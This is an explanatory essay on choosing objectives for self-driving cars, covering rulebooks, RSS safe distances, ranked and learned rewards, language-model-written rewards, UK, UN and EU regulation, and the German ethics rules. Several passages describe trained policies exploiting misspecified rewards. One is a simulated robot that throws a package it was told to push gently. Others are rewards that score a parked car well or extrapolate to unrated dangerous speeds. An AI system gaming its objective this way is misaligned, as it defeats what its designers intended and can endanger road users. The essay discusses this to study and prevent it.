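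The order can be partial, which means that designers may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Drive $x$ is at least as good as drive $y$ if every rule $r$ that $x$ breaks more badly has a higher-ranked rule $r'$ that $x$ breaks less badly:

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; r'(x) < r'(y) \text{ for some } r' \text{ ranked above } r$$

One of their examples closely resembles the delivery van. With three rules, and 1 for a breach, it looks like this:

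| Option | Stays blocked | Passes too close | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the centre line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the rule against staying blocked ranks above the clearance and lane-keeping rules, which are not ranked against each other. Squeezing past and crossing the line then both beat waiting, because each breaks only a lower rule. Neither beats the other, so the rulebook allows either. If the designers rank clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the line, and if they rank lane keeping higher, it squeezes past. Censi and colleagues got these two behaviours when they ran both orders on their planner with a stationary vehicle in the way.

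### A limit on following distance

Another approach sets a limit that the car must respect and leaves the planner free within it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a car has to stay far enough behind the one in front to avoid hitting it, whatever the front car does. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance, which in slightly simpler notation is

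$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may accelerate at up to $a$, and afterwards it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car can brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

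Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is a two-second gap. If the designers assume the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. So designers still have to choose numbers, but these describe brakes and road surfaces, which engineers can measure, unlike the value of a minute's delay.

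It has been proven that no collisions occur if everyone on the road follows the limits, as *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains. Other drivers won't always follow them, so the practical aim is that the car never causes a crash, even if it can't avoid every crash.

RSS doesn't specify where the car should go or how soon it should get there. A parked car satisfies the following-distance rule, so the planner still needs an objective that makes it drive. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS as a safety seal on a car's decisions, and warns that overly defensive driving would block traffic. This can happen when cars are oncoming. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which works through the proofs, explains that two cars approaching each other in one lane share responsibility, and that the safe distance allows for both accelerating throughout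 the response time before they brake. With the same response time and acceleration, and braking at 4 m/s², a car passing the van at 5 m/s and an oncoming car at 14 m/s need about 43 metres between them. If the oncoming cars are 30 metres apart, the car may never go round the van.

### Ranking inside a learning system

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner recommended ranking goals in their 2024 review of driving rewards. They and two colleagues have since tried this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which ranks five goals in this order: safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), low risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

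Their network predicts the future total for each goal separately. It also predicts a range of possible totals for each action instead of an average, because an action that usually goes well but occasionally ends in a crash can have a good average. The method reads each range at $K$ points, from bad luck to good, and finds the best value that any action reaches at each point. An action's score on goal $i$ depends on its average distance from those best values:

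$$\text{score}_i(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,Z_{i,k}(a) - \max_{a'} Z_{i,k}(a')\right|$$

where $Z_{i,k}(a)$ is the predicted total at point $k$, rescaled to make the goals comparable. Two actions tie on a goal if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The car discards the actions that lose on safety, compares the rest on risk, and continues down the list. If several actions are left at the end, it picks one at random. Training applies the same filter, so the network doesn't learn to expect progress that only an unsafe action could bring.

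Suppose the safety values for going are −1, 0 and 0 at three points, which average −0.33, while waiting has 0 at all three. With a tolerance of 0.2, the car rules out going. With a tolerance of 0.4, the two options tie on safety, and if they also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car goes because that makes more progress.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator, at three intersections that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. They trained each version three times. The table shows how often the car got through at three traffic densities, and how often it crashed at the highest density.

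| Method | Success, half traffic | Success, three-quarters | Success, full traffic | Collisions, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7% | 51.3% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 70.4% | 53.2% | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 67.9% | 63.7% | 35.3% |

The best ranked version beat the plain weighted sum by 8 to 20 percentage points. The comparison is reasonably fair because the weights already reflected the order of the goals. But most of the gain in full traffic depended on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.4, ranking did worse in full traffic than the larger network with a weighted sum.

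How the network compared actions mattered even more. When the researchers kept the ranking, with a tolerance of 0.4, but judged each action only by the average of its worst outcomes, success in full traffic fell to 22.4%, about half the rate of the weighted sum. So ranking helps only if the network can tell which action is safer. Even the best version crashed in more than a third of its attempts in full traffic, although it ranked safety first.

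### Small gains at the top of the list

Under a strict ranking, the smallest gain in a higher goal outweighs any loss in a lower one. Crossing the line to pass the van carries a small crash risk, and waiting carries none. If crash risk comes first and there is no tolerance, the car waits for as long as the van stands there. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly warn that a strict ranking may leave the car stationary, giving up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance.

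Their tolerance seems to prevent the car from getting stuck. For the best version, successes, collisions and departures from the road add up to almost exactly 100% of attempts at every traffic density, so hardly any can have ended with the car stuck. When they applied the ranking only while driving and not during training, about 3% to 5% of attempts ended in none of these three ways.

However, a tolerance can make the car's choice depend on options that it doesn't take. Suppose the car treats crash risks as equal if they differ by no more than 0.002, and then prefers more progress:

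| Option | Crash risk | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Cross slowly | 0.0015 | 5 |
| Cross fast | 0.003 | 10 |

Crossing fast is 0.003 riskier than waiting, so the car discards it. Crossing slowly ties with waiting on risk and makes more progress, so the car chooses it. Now suppose the planner fails to produce the option to wait. The two remaining risks differ by only 0.0015, so they tie, and the car crosses fast. The car drives more dangerously because it lost an option it would not have chosen. This can't happen with a weighted sum, because each option's score is independent of the others.

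### Who chooses the order?

A ranking only requires deciding which goal comes first, which is often easier than deciding how much each is worth. Most people would put children at a school bus ahead of a delayed city bus, even if they couldn't say how much more the children matter, and Waymo's remedy for its school-bus fault changed that priority. But somebody still has to decide the ranking, and that decision can have serious consequences.

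In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, a car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the opposite lane and one driving on the wrong side, in the car's own lane. The car cannot stop in time. If its only rule is to avoid collisions, it swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If the designers rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle, which makes the crash harder but not the car's fault.

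Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices, and that national and global regulations should set the important priorities after public debate. Their system had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, of which only human safety has a settled place, at the top. If there are twelve groups, the other eleven can be ordered in almost 40 million ways, though many of them may rarely conflict.

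A ranking doesn't need to order every pair of objectives. When Abouelazm and colleagues left risk and lane keeping unranked relative to each other, the success rate in full traffic was 64.2%, about the same as with a complete ranking. In medium traffic, it was about five percentage points lower than with a complete ranking.

Ranked rules can still involve weights, since Censi and colleagues let designers combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In one test, the weight determined how the car changed lanes before a junction. Adding a rule later is also risky. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is certain to preserve all the existing preferences only if it goes at the bottom of the list, but a safety rule that the designers forgot will usually belong near the top.

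### When nothing is allowed

Fixed limits can rule out every option. Suppose a car must never cross the centre line, must pass obstacles with a metre to spare, and must not block a lane for more than a minute. If it has been stuck behind a stopped van for a minute, it will break a limit whether it waits or passes. Engineers then have to provide a fallback, often stopping, which the limits may also forbid.

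Rulebooks avoid this because they do not rule out any option as infeasible. They compare how badly each option breaks each rule, so there is always a least bad choice. The filter in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also always leaves at least one action, but that action may still be bad if the option set contains nothing better.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* places its limit on averages. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J_R$ whose expected harm $J_C$ stays below a limit $d$:

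$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A limit on average risk still allows bad behaviour some of the time. In the original example, squeezing past was worth 10 points before counting crash risk, and crossing the line was worth 5. If the average crash risk may be at most 0.01, the best policy squeezes past 31% of the vans and crosses the line for the rest. To prevent the squeezing, the designers would have to limit the risk of each decision.

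### Inferring the objective from driving

Many people drive well but can't say how they weigh delay against danger. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover those weights from recorded driving. The classical form assumes the experts acted almost optimally and looks for a reward that scores their behaviour highly (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*). A system trained by imitation copies the drivers' actions, but a recovered reward can also be used to judge actions in scenes that nobody recorded.

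Suppose a driver behind the van crosses the centre line, and their preferences have the same form as the original score. Since they preferred crossing to squeezing past, their weight on crash risk $W$ must be above about 172. Since they preferred crossing to waiting, it must be below 5,000. Drivers also make mistakes, so a common version assumes only that better options are more likely:

$$P(a \mid W) = \frac{e^{\beta S_W(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta S_W(b)}}$$

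where $S_W(a)$ is the score of option $a$ and $\beta$ is how reliably the driver picks the best one. Training then finds the weight that makes the recorded choices most probable.

The main weakness is that very different rewards can explain the same driving, as the range from 172 to 5,000 shows. More recordings narrow the range only if they include choices that depend on the weight. To explain a driver's behaviour, the method can also use only the terms in the score. If none covers a cyclist's comfort, a driver who hangs back behind cyclists may look like someone who dislikes speed.

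### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* in 2017 for cases where designers have written a reward but may have got it wrong. The method treats the written reward $\tilde w$ as evidence about the intended one, $w^*$:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*)\,P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is how plausible the intended reward $w^*$ was before seeing the written reward $\tilde w$. $P(\tilde w \mid w^*)$ is high if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under $w^*$ in the scenes the designers had in mind. The written reward is therefore strong evidence of what the designers wanted in those scenes and weaker evidence of what they would want in others.

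Suppose the designers wrote $W$ = 100 after testing only on streets where squeezing past was impossible. On those streets, every weight below 5,000 makes the car cross the line, so their choice of 100 shows only that the intended weight is probably below 5,000. If the car then comes to a street wide enough to squeeze past and takes the 100 literally, it squeezes past. If it instead treats all weights up to 5,000 as equally likely, crossing averages 2.5 points and squeezing past averages −65, so it crosses.

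The method protects the car against a new option the designers had not considered. But it must be told which scenes they did consider, and it can only reinterpret terms that are in the reward. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, make a similar criticism of a later version in which people choose between reward functions. That version assumes that every component of the reward is known in advance and that people understand how each one affects behaviour.

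### Comparisons and corrections

People can also judge driving without seeing any formula. Raters watch two drives and choose the better one, and a network called a *reward model* learns to give the preferred drive a higher score. A standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers drive $A$ to drive $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

where $R$ is the network's score. If raters prefer $A$ three times out of four, training pushes the difference towards 1.1 points. The network can learn about fear or courtesy without anyone defining them, provided that the raters notice them and the network's input contains the relevant information.

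Gajcin and colleagues used corrections instead of comparisons. Their method trains a policy for a while, shows a person its ten highest-scoring drives, and lets the person mark bad stretches and say what was wrong. Software then generates 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, all keeping the feature the person objected to. A network learns to recognise such behaviour, and its output becomes a penalty in the next round of training.

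In their highway test, the original reward covered crashes and speed but not lane changes. The "user" was a program that objected to more than two lane changes in five steps. After 50 rounds and an average of 123 marked stretches, the policy changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the correct reward. The test doesn't show that people would mark drives as consistently as the program did, and anyone who could state the rule so exactly could also have put it in the reward. The penalty needed a weight too, and only the largest of the three tested worked within 50 rounds.

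### Rewards from language and vision models

Language models can now write reward functions, and vision models can judge the results. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked for a driver that would win races in the video game while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained drivers on five of them. A vision-language model then compared the drivers in pairs, and a person commented on the winner. The researchers compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained with a reward function that experts had refined by hand. A driver counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five Sophy drivers.

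| Method | Valid drivers | Better average finish than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The vision-language model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons, almost as often as people agreed with each other (79%). Agreement fell to 63% when the model had the videos but no driving data. The model was therefore a useful judge, but the system still could not reliably produce valid drivers without a person. The experiment used one car and one track, and a race has a much clearer goal than a trip through a city.

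The generated rewards were also less varied than they seem. They were still weighted sums, and after Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights, the rewards correlated almost perfectly with the system's own best reward. Writing ten rewards therefore mostly meant trying ten sets of weights, which may not reveal a factor that all ten omit.

Lee and colleagues found a related problem in robotics. *Eureka*, a system that revises reward code using numerical results, trained a simulated humanoid to deliver a package by throwing it, although the instruction was to push it gently. Lee and colleagues' system, which uses a vision-language model to describe what went wrong in videos of the robot, produced one that pushed the package. A numerical measure of success can miss the difference between throwing and pushing. However, another language model graded how well the robots followed instructions, and the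 two models may miss the same mistakes.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses models to produce the reward for driving directly. A network that measures how well pictures match sentences compares a view of the scene from above with two descriptions, "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The reward rises with similarity to the first and falls with similarity to the second. If a detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal, a larger model describes the danger from recent camera images, and similarity to that description also lowers the reward. The combined result sets a target speed. The models run only during training, so they don't slow the car's decisions on the road.

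Huang and colleagues trained each policy in one CARLA town and tested it on ten new routes there:

| Reward | Average speed | Routes completed | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned sum (Chen-SAC) | 24.3 km/h | 50% | 16.0 km/h |
| Two fixed sentences (VLM-RL) | 14.4 km/h | 40% | 10.1 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 14.5 km/h | 57% | 1.8 km/h |
| Description of danger only (LORD) | 0.4 km/h | 0% | 1.5 km/h |
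| Similarity to a described goal (VLM-RM) | 0.1 km/h | 0% | 0 km/h |

With three training runs each, and results that varied by 10 to 15 points between runs, 57% is not clearly better than 50%. The reduction in collision speed is more convincing. The last two rewards produced cars that barely moved. Designers who write rewards in sentences instead of formulas still have to check what score the reward gives a parked car, as Knox and colleagues did in their audit.

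### Do ratings cover rare dangers?

Raters see few dangerous scenes unless somebody selects them. Suppose a certain danger appears in one clip in 100,000. A set of 10,000 randomly chosen pairs contains 20,000 clips, so it has about an 18% chance of including even one example. Designers can add examples by searching fleet records for near misses or by simulating dangerous scenes, but they have to know what to look for.

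Even raters who see a risky move may not recognise the risk. Squeezing past the van ended in a crash 3% of the time, so 97% of the clips show a quick, smooth pass. Suppose raters judge only by what happens, and prefer squeezing to crossing whenever nobody gets hurt. They would choose squeezing about 97% of the time, and the reward model would score it about 3.5 points higher, even though it is thirty times as dangerous as crossing. Careful raters would notice the narrow gap, but a camera view may not show how narrow it is. An accurate estimate of the risk would help them.

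Model judges can have gaps too. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the penalties for collisions and let training continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Of the three methods compared, VLM-RL, whose two sentences mention only cars, had the fewest collisions with vehicles but the most with those road users. It averaged 608 such collisions during training, compared with 476 for DriveVLM-RL. DriveVLM-RL's descriptions of people and bicycles probably helped, but the total varied widely between runs, and 27% of its last 100 attempts still included such a collision.

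### Actions that nobody rated

A reward model can be accurate on the driving people rated but wrong about other driving. Suppose raters saw cars pass a van at 10, 20 and 30 km/h and gave them 4, 6 and 8 points, because the slower cars held up traffic. A model that extends this linear trend gives 14 points for passing at 60 km/h. A policy trained to maximise the score will pass at that speed if it can, even though no rater approved of it.

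In both Ma's and Gajcin's experiments, the remedy is to keep asking people for feedback as the behaviour changes. The Gran Turismo results suggest that this matters, since removing the human comments after each round reduced the number of valid drivers from ten to three. Showing people the highest-scoring drives is also a good way to look for loopholes, because drives that exploit one should be among them. But each round requires more training and human attention, and a car company would have to do this in simulation before the new behaviour reached the road. Quantilizers, which stay close to familiar driving, offer another safeguard.

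DriveVLM-RL also did badly in four unfamiliar towns, where it completed an average of 5.8% of routes, against 14.3% for a policy trained with a hand-written reward that favours smooth driving. Its policy may not have learned to handle those roads. The result doesn't show that its reward was wrong there, because the reward is used only during training.

Designers can limit the damage from a bad learned reward by ranking it below fixed safety rules, so that it decides only among options that those rules rank equally. Censi and colleagues suggest learning lower-ranked details, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, so that the car adapts to local habits. But if options count as equal when their crash risks differ by up to 0.002, a bad learned reward can still make the car take that much extra risk every time. In a fleet that passes 1,000 stopped vans a day, that would mean about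 two extra crashes a day.

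## Do law and ethics supply the overall objective?

A tolerance that leads to two extra crashes a day imposes a risk on other people, and engineers have no special authority to decide how large that risk should be. Parliaments and public committees have a better claim to decide, and several have tried to state how an automated car should drive. A planner could use such a statement as its objective only if the statement ranked the car's options. Existing laws and ethical rules rank some of them but leave most everyday trade-offs to the developer.

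### Careful and competent drivers

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide the judgement about safety. The Act requires the government to write it so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make Britain's roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was to run until 9 September, and the final statement was to go to Parliament in 2027.

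*Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. A court can apply it after the event, and only has to decide whether the driver's action was acceptable, not which action would have been best. A planner has to compare its options before it acts, often when several of them would be acceptable.

The government asked the public and industry what the phrase means, but no clear definition emerged. Respondents mostly listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Engineers could record such drivers or ask them to judge a car's driving, but they would still have to infer the objective from what those drivers did or preferred.

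The British draft contains ten principles. Vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. They should interact safely with vulnerable people and the emergency services, stay within the limits of their design and suit the territory where they operate. Any human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

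The remaining principle limits how a car may distribute risk. It should improve safety for everyone without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose human drivers in some area kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, while automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. The cars would pass a standard that counted only total deaths, but this principle gives the government a reason to refuse them. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* also includes legal and wider ethical issues in deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. But the draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so a developer can't tell whether 21 pedestrian deaths would be acceptable.

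None of the ten principles mentions making progress. That is understandable in a statement about safety, but it makes them little help when a car is stuck behind a delivery van. The Highway Code is more useful here because it lets a driver cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. Crossing is legal in that situation, so a planner that subtracts points for it has the wrong objective. The developer still has to decide how far away an oncoming car must be for the road to count as clear.

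The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. One reason was that British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets it. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles (an invented figure), a vehicle would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before its makers could be 95% confident that it did at least as well. A target would also be more useful for judging a finished system than for building one, because a crash rate for the whole fleet doesn't determine which path a car should take past the van.

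### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the first global framework for automated driving, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries that have signed the underlying 1998 agreement, including the United States, are expected to start adopting some or all of the regulation into their own law, but can decline. A companion text, draft Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval under a separate 1958 agreement. The parties to that agreement have six months to object under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

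The standard, almost the same as the British one, is that a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the draft global regulation, as summarised by the campaign group Consumer Reports (2026), a car had to follow traffic rules, respond to relevant objects, react appropriately to priority vehicles, avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic and prevent collisions. Two of these goals conflicted in Waymo's school-bus recall. By the company's account, a feature meant to stop its cars from impeding priority vehicles led them to drive past buses that the law required them to wait for. The summary does not rank the two goals, so a developer has to work out what "appropriately" means.

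Manufacturers have to defend their choices in a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to meeting records at GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on this argument, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Without a fixed test, developers can't tune a car to pass it, but the manufacturer both chooses the trade-offs and writes the argument for them. Consumer Reports objects that comparing the car with a hypothetical human is insufficient without objective criteria, and that a safety case could become mere paperwork unless someone independent checks it. In spring 2026 the working party was still drafting guidance on how to interpret the requirements, with discussion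 due that September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

Even rules for a narrow task leave important choices open. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves. They may not exceed 30 km/h, and they must avoid hitting anything in the path ahead. Within those limits, the manufacturer specifies the top speed, the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable person the system can detect and react to. Suppose a car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 9.4 metres to stop from 30 km/h but 1.6 metres from 10 km/h. The manufacturer decides how much slower parking can be in exchange for a shorter stopping distance, and how small a child the car has to detect. An approval authority then sets the criteria for passing the tests.

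### Germany's twenty rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed fourteen people, including a former constitutional judge, a bishop, several professors and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The group, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules. Under these rules, a government should license automated driving only if it reduces harm compared with human driving. In an unavoidable accident, a car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person, and it must not choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition.

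The second of these is a ranked objective, and the commission knew it could go wrong. Damaging property to protect people could cause an oil spill from a tanker or the failure of a city's power grid, and so hurt more people than it saved. The commission kept the rule because it seemed workable and would give the right answer in most cases. The rule also doesn't specify how likely an injury has to be. A planner that followed it literally would wreck a parked car to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising someone.

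The commission held that programming a car to minimise the number of people injured may be justifiable if this lowers everyone's risk equally. It compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify in advance. Suppose a car is certain to hit either a group of five people or one person alone, and each of the six was equally likely beforehand to be the one alone. Steering towards the one person gives everyone a 1 in 6 chance of being hit, compared with 5 in 6 for steering towards the group, so all six would have reason to agree to it in advance. But if cyclists usually ride alone and other people are usually in groups, the same program raises cyclists' risk by steering cars towards them, and the justification fails.

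Even so, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where everyone involved is already in danger.

The commission also distinguished *learning* systems, which engineers train during development, from *self-learning* systems, which keep improving on the road. Self-learning systems worried it more, because each car would gradually learn different things. It recommended keeping them away from safety-critical functions until there is enough certainty that they judge situations correctly and meet safety requirements. In 2017 that left uses such as adapting to a driver's personal style. A robotaxi whose software changes only when the company installs a new release is a learning system in this sense, so the restriction wouldn't apply to it. The rules also don't cover what score such a system should learn to maximise.

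The commission doubted that anyone could write the objective for the hardest cases. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find that the driver was not to blame. Judges decide this afterwards, when they know the circumstances, and the commission argued that programmers can't readily turn such judgements into general instructions in advance.

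### Two options on a hillside

The commission illustrates such a case with a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. The car can go over the cliff, killing the driver, or continue towards the children. This is a version of the *trolley problem*, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person.

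The example poses a dilemma only because it allows two actions. A real car could also brake, or it could have slowed down before it reached the children or taken another road. Suppose it can see 40 metres ahead, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 7 m/s². From 80 km/h it needs about 46 metres to stop, so it would reach the children at 34 km/h. From 70 km/h it needs 37 metres and stops in time. Driving 10 km/h slower removes the dilemma and adds about six seconds per kilometre. The decision that mattered came several seconds earlier, when the planner chose the car's speed with nobody in sight.

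The commission similarly wrote in another rule that designers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for example by keeping cars to traffic environments they can control, improving sensors and brakes, and making the cars drive defensively.

In *The Folly of Trolleys*, a 2018 paper for the Brookings Institution, Heather Roff argued that the trolley problem's single forced choice is a poor model for designing self-driving cars. A car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty, and its designers' values enter through the objective for the whole series. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, from the same year, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich pointed out that the dilemma requires a car with too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom it hits. He thought everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view, raise harder questions and come up far more often.

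Patrick Lin has defended trolley dilemmas by comparing them to laboratory experiments, which are also unrealistic because they isolate one factor from everything else that might affect the result. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling answered several objections, including the claim that such cases will never happen. A case doesn't have to happen to help show which moral considerations count, and the same considerations may apply when a car only exposes people to risk.

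The defenders are right that some conflicts remain when the car has more options. A car overtaking a cyclist can move further out, which protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. The car has to choose a position, and each one divides the risk differently. But the trolley problem doesn't help much with that choice, because it treats the deaths as certain and leaves out delay. The car has to compare small risks to different people and decide whether to accept any of them to avoid waiting behind the cyclist.

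### A planner that shares out risk

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, all at the Technical University of Munich, published a planner in 2023 that tries to make this comparison explicit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* starts in the usual way, by generating many candidate trajectories with different speeds and sideways positions. For each candidate $a$ and each road user $i$, the planner estimates a risk

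$$R_i(a) = p_i(a)\,H_i(a)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision and $H_i$ the harm it would do to that person. The probability comes from a prediction of where others may go, and the harm depends on factors such as mass, speed and the angle of impact.

The planner then combines five principles. It tries to reduce the total risk, to treat people equally and to give priority to whoever is worst off. It also takes account of who is responsible for the danger, and it sets a maximum acceptable risk. In a simplified form, with only the first three principles, the cost of a path is

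$$J(a) = w_T \sum_i R_i + w_E \sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j| + w_M \max_i R_i$$

The weights $w_T$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ determine how much each principle counts, and the car takes the path with the lowest cost. The table applies this to overtaking a cyclist, using invented risk values.

| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total risk | Sum of differences | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
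| Pass close | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Leave more room | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Swing wide at speed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

A planner that minimised only total risk would pass close to the cyclist, who would then bear three-quarters of that risk. With all three weights at 1, the options score 24, 17 and 20, so the car chooses the lowest score and leaves more room. But if the designers raise the weight on equality above 1.75, the car swings wide at speed, which puts all three people at greater risk than leaving more room would. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Combining several principles reduces the problem only if the weights are right.

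The choice of path also depends on which options the planner considers. If the car could wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming driver had passed, with a risk of 1 for each person, waiting would match or beat all three paths on every principle. To overtake in steady traffic, the planner therefore also needs a value for progress, which again requires an exchange rate between safety and delay.

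Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp tested their principles in a large set of simulated traffic scenes. Such simulations can show how changing a principle moves risk from one road user to another, but not which distribution is fair. The results also depend on the planner's estimates of risk. If the planner underestimates the harm to cyclists, a distribution that looks equal in the simulation will put too much risk on them.

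Still, the method has an advantage over a score that gives every collision the same penalty, because it keeps a separate figure for each person. An outsider with the weights and estimates could see who bears the risk. This might help British regulators judge whether a car disproportionately increases the risk to some group.

### Who may set the weights?

Somebody has to choose a value for $w_E$, and at present that is usually the developer. Developers know most about how the system works, and they may be liable when it fails. But their customers sit inside the car, so developers have a commercial reason to favour passengers over cyclists. The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* carries an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", and few people would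 disagree with that.

Owners could choose for themselves, but their choices would affect everyone else. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2016 that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Suppose a selfish setting lowers an owner's risk by 1 and raises other people's combined risk by 2. Each owner gains by choosing it, but if everyone does, everyone's risk rises by 1. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made a similar argument in 2016 to defend a single mandatory setting for all cars.

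The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, gives some idea of what a public vote might produce. It asked people around the world whom a car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. Respondents tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The German rules agree with the first preference, allow the second only under conditions and forbid the third. A government that took its weights from the survey would therefore break their rule against choosing by age, which is meant to protect people from this kind of majority preference. The survey also offered only two actions, each certain to kill someone, so it didn't measure how much extra risk a passenger should accept to give a cyclist another half metre of room.

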